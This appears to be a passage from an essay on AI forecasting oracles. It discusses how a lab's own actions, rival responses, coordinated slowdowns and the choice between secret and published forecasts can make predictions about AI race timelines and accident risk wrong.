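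Even if shared erasure worked perfectly, the reader's own actions could still make a forecast wrong. A lab might ask when its main rival will finish an automated AI researcher. The forecast assumes that the lab follows its default policy, but the rival may change its plans once it sees the lab do something else.

Suppose the lab will finish its own system in 15 months and the oracle forecasts that the rival will take 18. The lab considers pausing for 6 months.

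| Rival's response to the pause | Lab finishes | Rival finishes | Result for the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | Month 21 | Month 18 | 3 months behind |
| Pauses for 6 months too | Month 21 | Month 24 | 3 months ahead |
| Speeds up and saves 4 months | Month 21 | Month 14 | 7 months behind |

The baseline forecast is 18 months in all three cases. Taken at face value, it implies that the lab would lose its lead if it paused, which is wrong if the rival would pause too. If the lab speeds up, the rival may do the same, and 18 months may then be an overestimate.

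The New Indian Express describes a model of such races by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model produces four situations, depending on the size of the lead, the value of winning, the harm from losing control and doubts about whether there is a prize. Both sides may pause, both may race, or both may prefer to pause but fear that the other won't. In the fourth, the leader pauses and the laggard races. A lab therefore needs to know which situation it is in, and it can't determine this from a forecast of when its rival would finish if the lab took its default action.

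Rival labs can respond to one another within hours. On September 12, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for labs to improve their models more slowly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed slower development over nine hours that day. A forecast of their public positions that assumed Amodei would stay silent could have been out of date by the evening.

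It is hard to say how much of this response the essay caused, because some of the labs might have changed their position anyway. An Anthropic researcher had recently resigned with a public warning, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, as saying the company had been discussing the subject for weeks. Endorsing a slowdown is also much easier than carrying one out.

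Not everyone moved in the same direction. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the slowdown and Xi called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". A lab that estimated its influence only from how other American labs reacted would have badly misjudged how governments would react.

An agreement changes the outcome more than a pause by one lab does, because it is meant to change what both sides do. A baseline forecast can still help a negotiator if the default is to sign nothing, since it then describes what will happen if the talks fail. If the two sides would probably sign by default, the forecast makes the agreement look less useful than it is, as the 2 per cent accident forecast did with the lab's safeguards. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, says that every company and country is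 under intense pressure not to slow down alone. So a forecast that a rival will not slow down may be true only because there is no agreement, and is a poor reason for refusing to negotiate one.

### Secret and published answers

An institution can reduce its oracle's influence by keeping the answers secret. In the bank example, suppose 0.4 of the 0.6 comes from depositors who see the published forecasts and 0.2 from what the governments do after reading them, such as moving their money out of the bank. If the governments keep their forecasts secret, only the 0.2 remains. With separate draws, two oracles then report 22 per cent instead of 29, ten report 24 instead of 43, and very many report 25 instead of 50.

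Secrecy cannot remove the remaining influence, because other people can see what a government does. They may also guess at the forecast behind the action, as the depositors did when they saw the inspectors arrive, and they may guess something worse than the actual forecast.

Publishing forecasts lets everyone see each other's forecasts and correct for them. If ten governments each publish 43.5 per cent, and one of them knows how strongly depositors react, it can subtract the effect of the other nine ($0.54 \times 43.5 = 23.5$ points) and recover the original 20. If the forecasts were secret, it would have to guess what the other governments' forecasts were.

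A published forecast might also persuade a rival to slow down. In the race model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would harm it more. A public forecast of a serious accident could have that effect if the rival believed it, while a secret one could influence the rival only through what its reader did. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. The newspaper would probably treat an alarming forecast from an American lab's oracle with the same suspicion. A forecast from an oracle that both countries had helped to test would be harder to dismiss.
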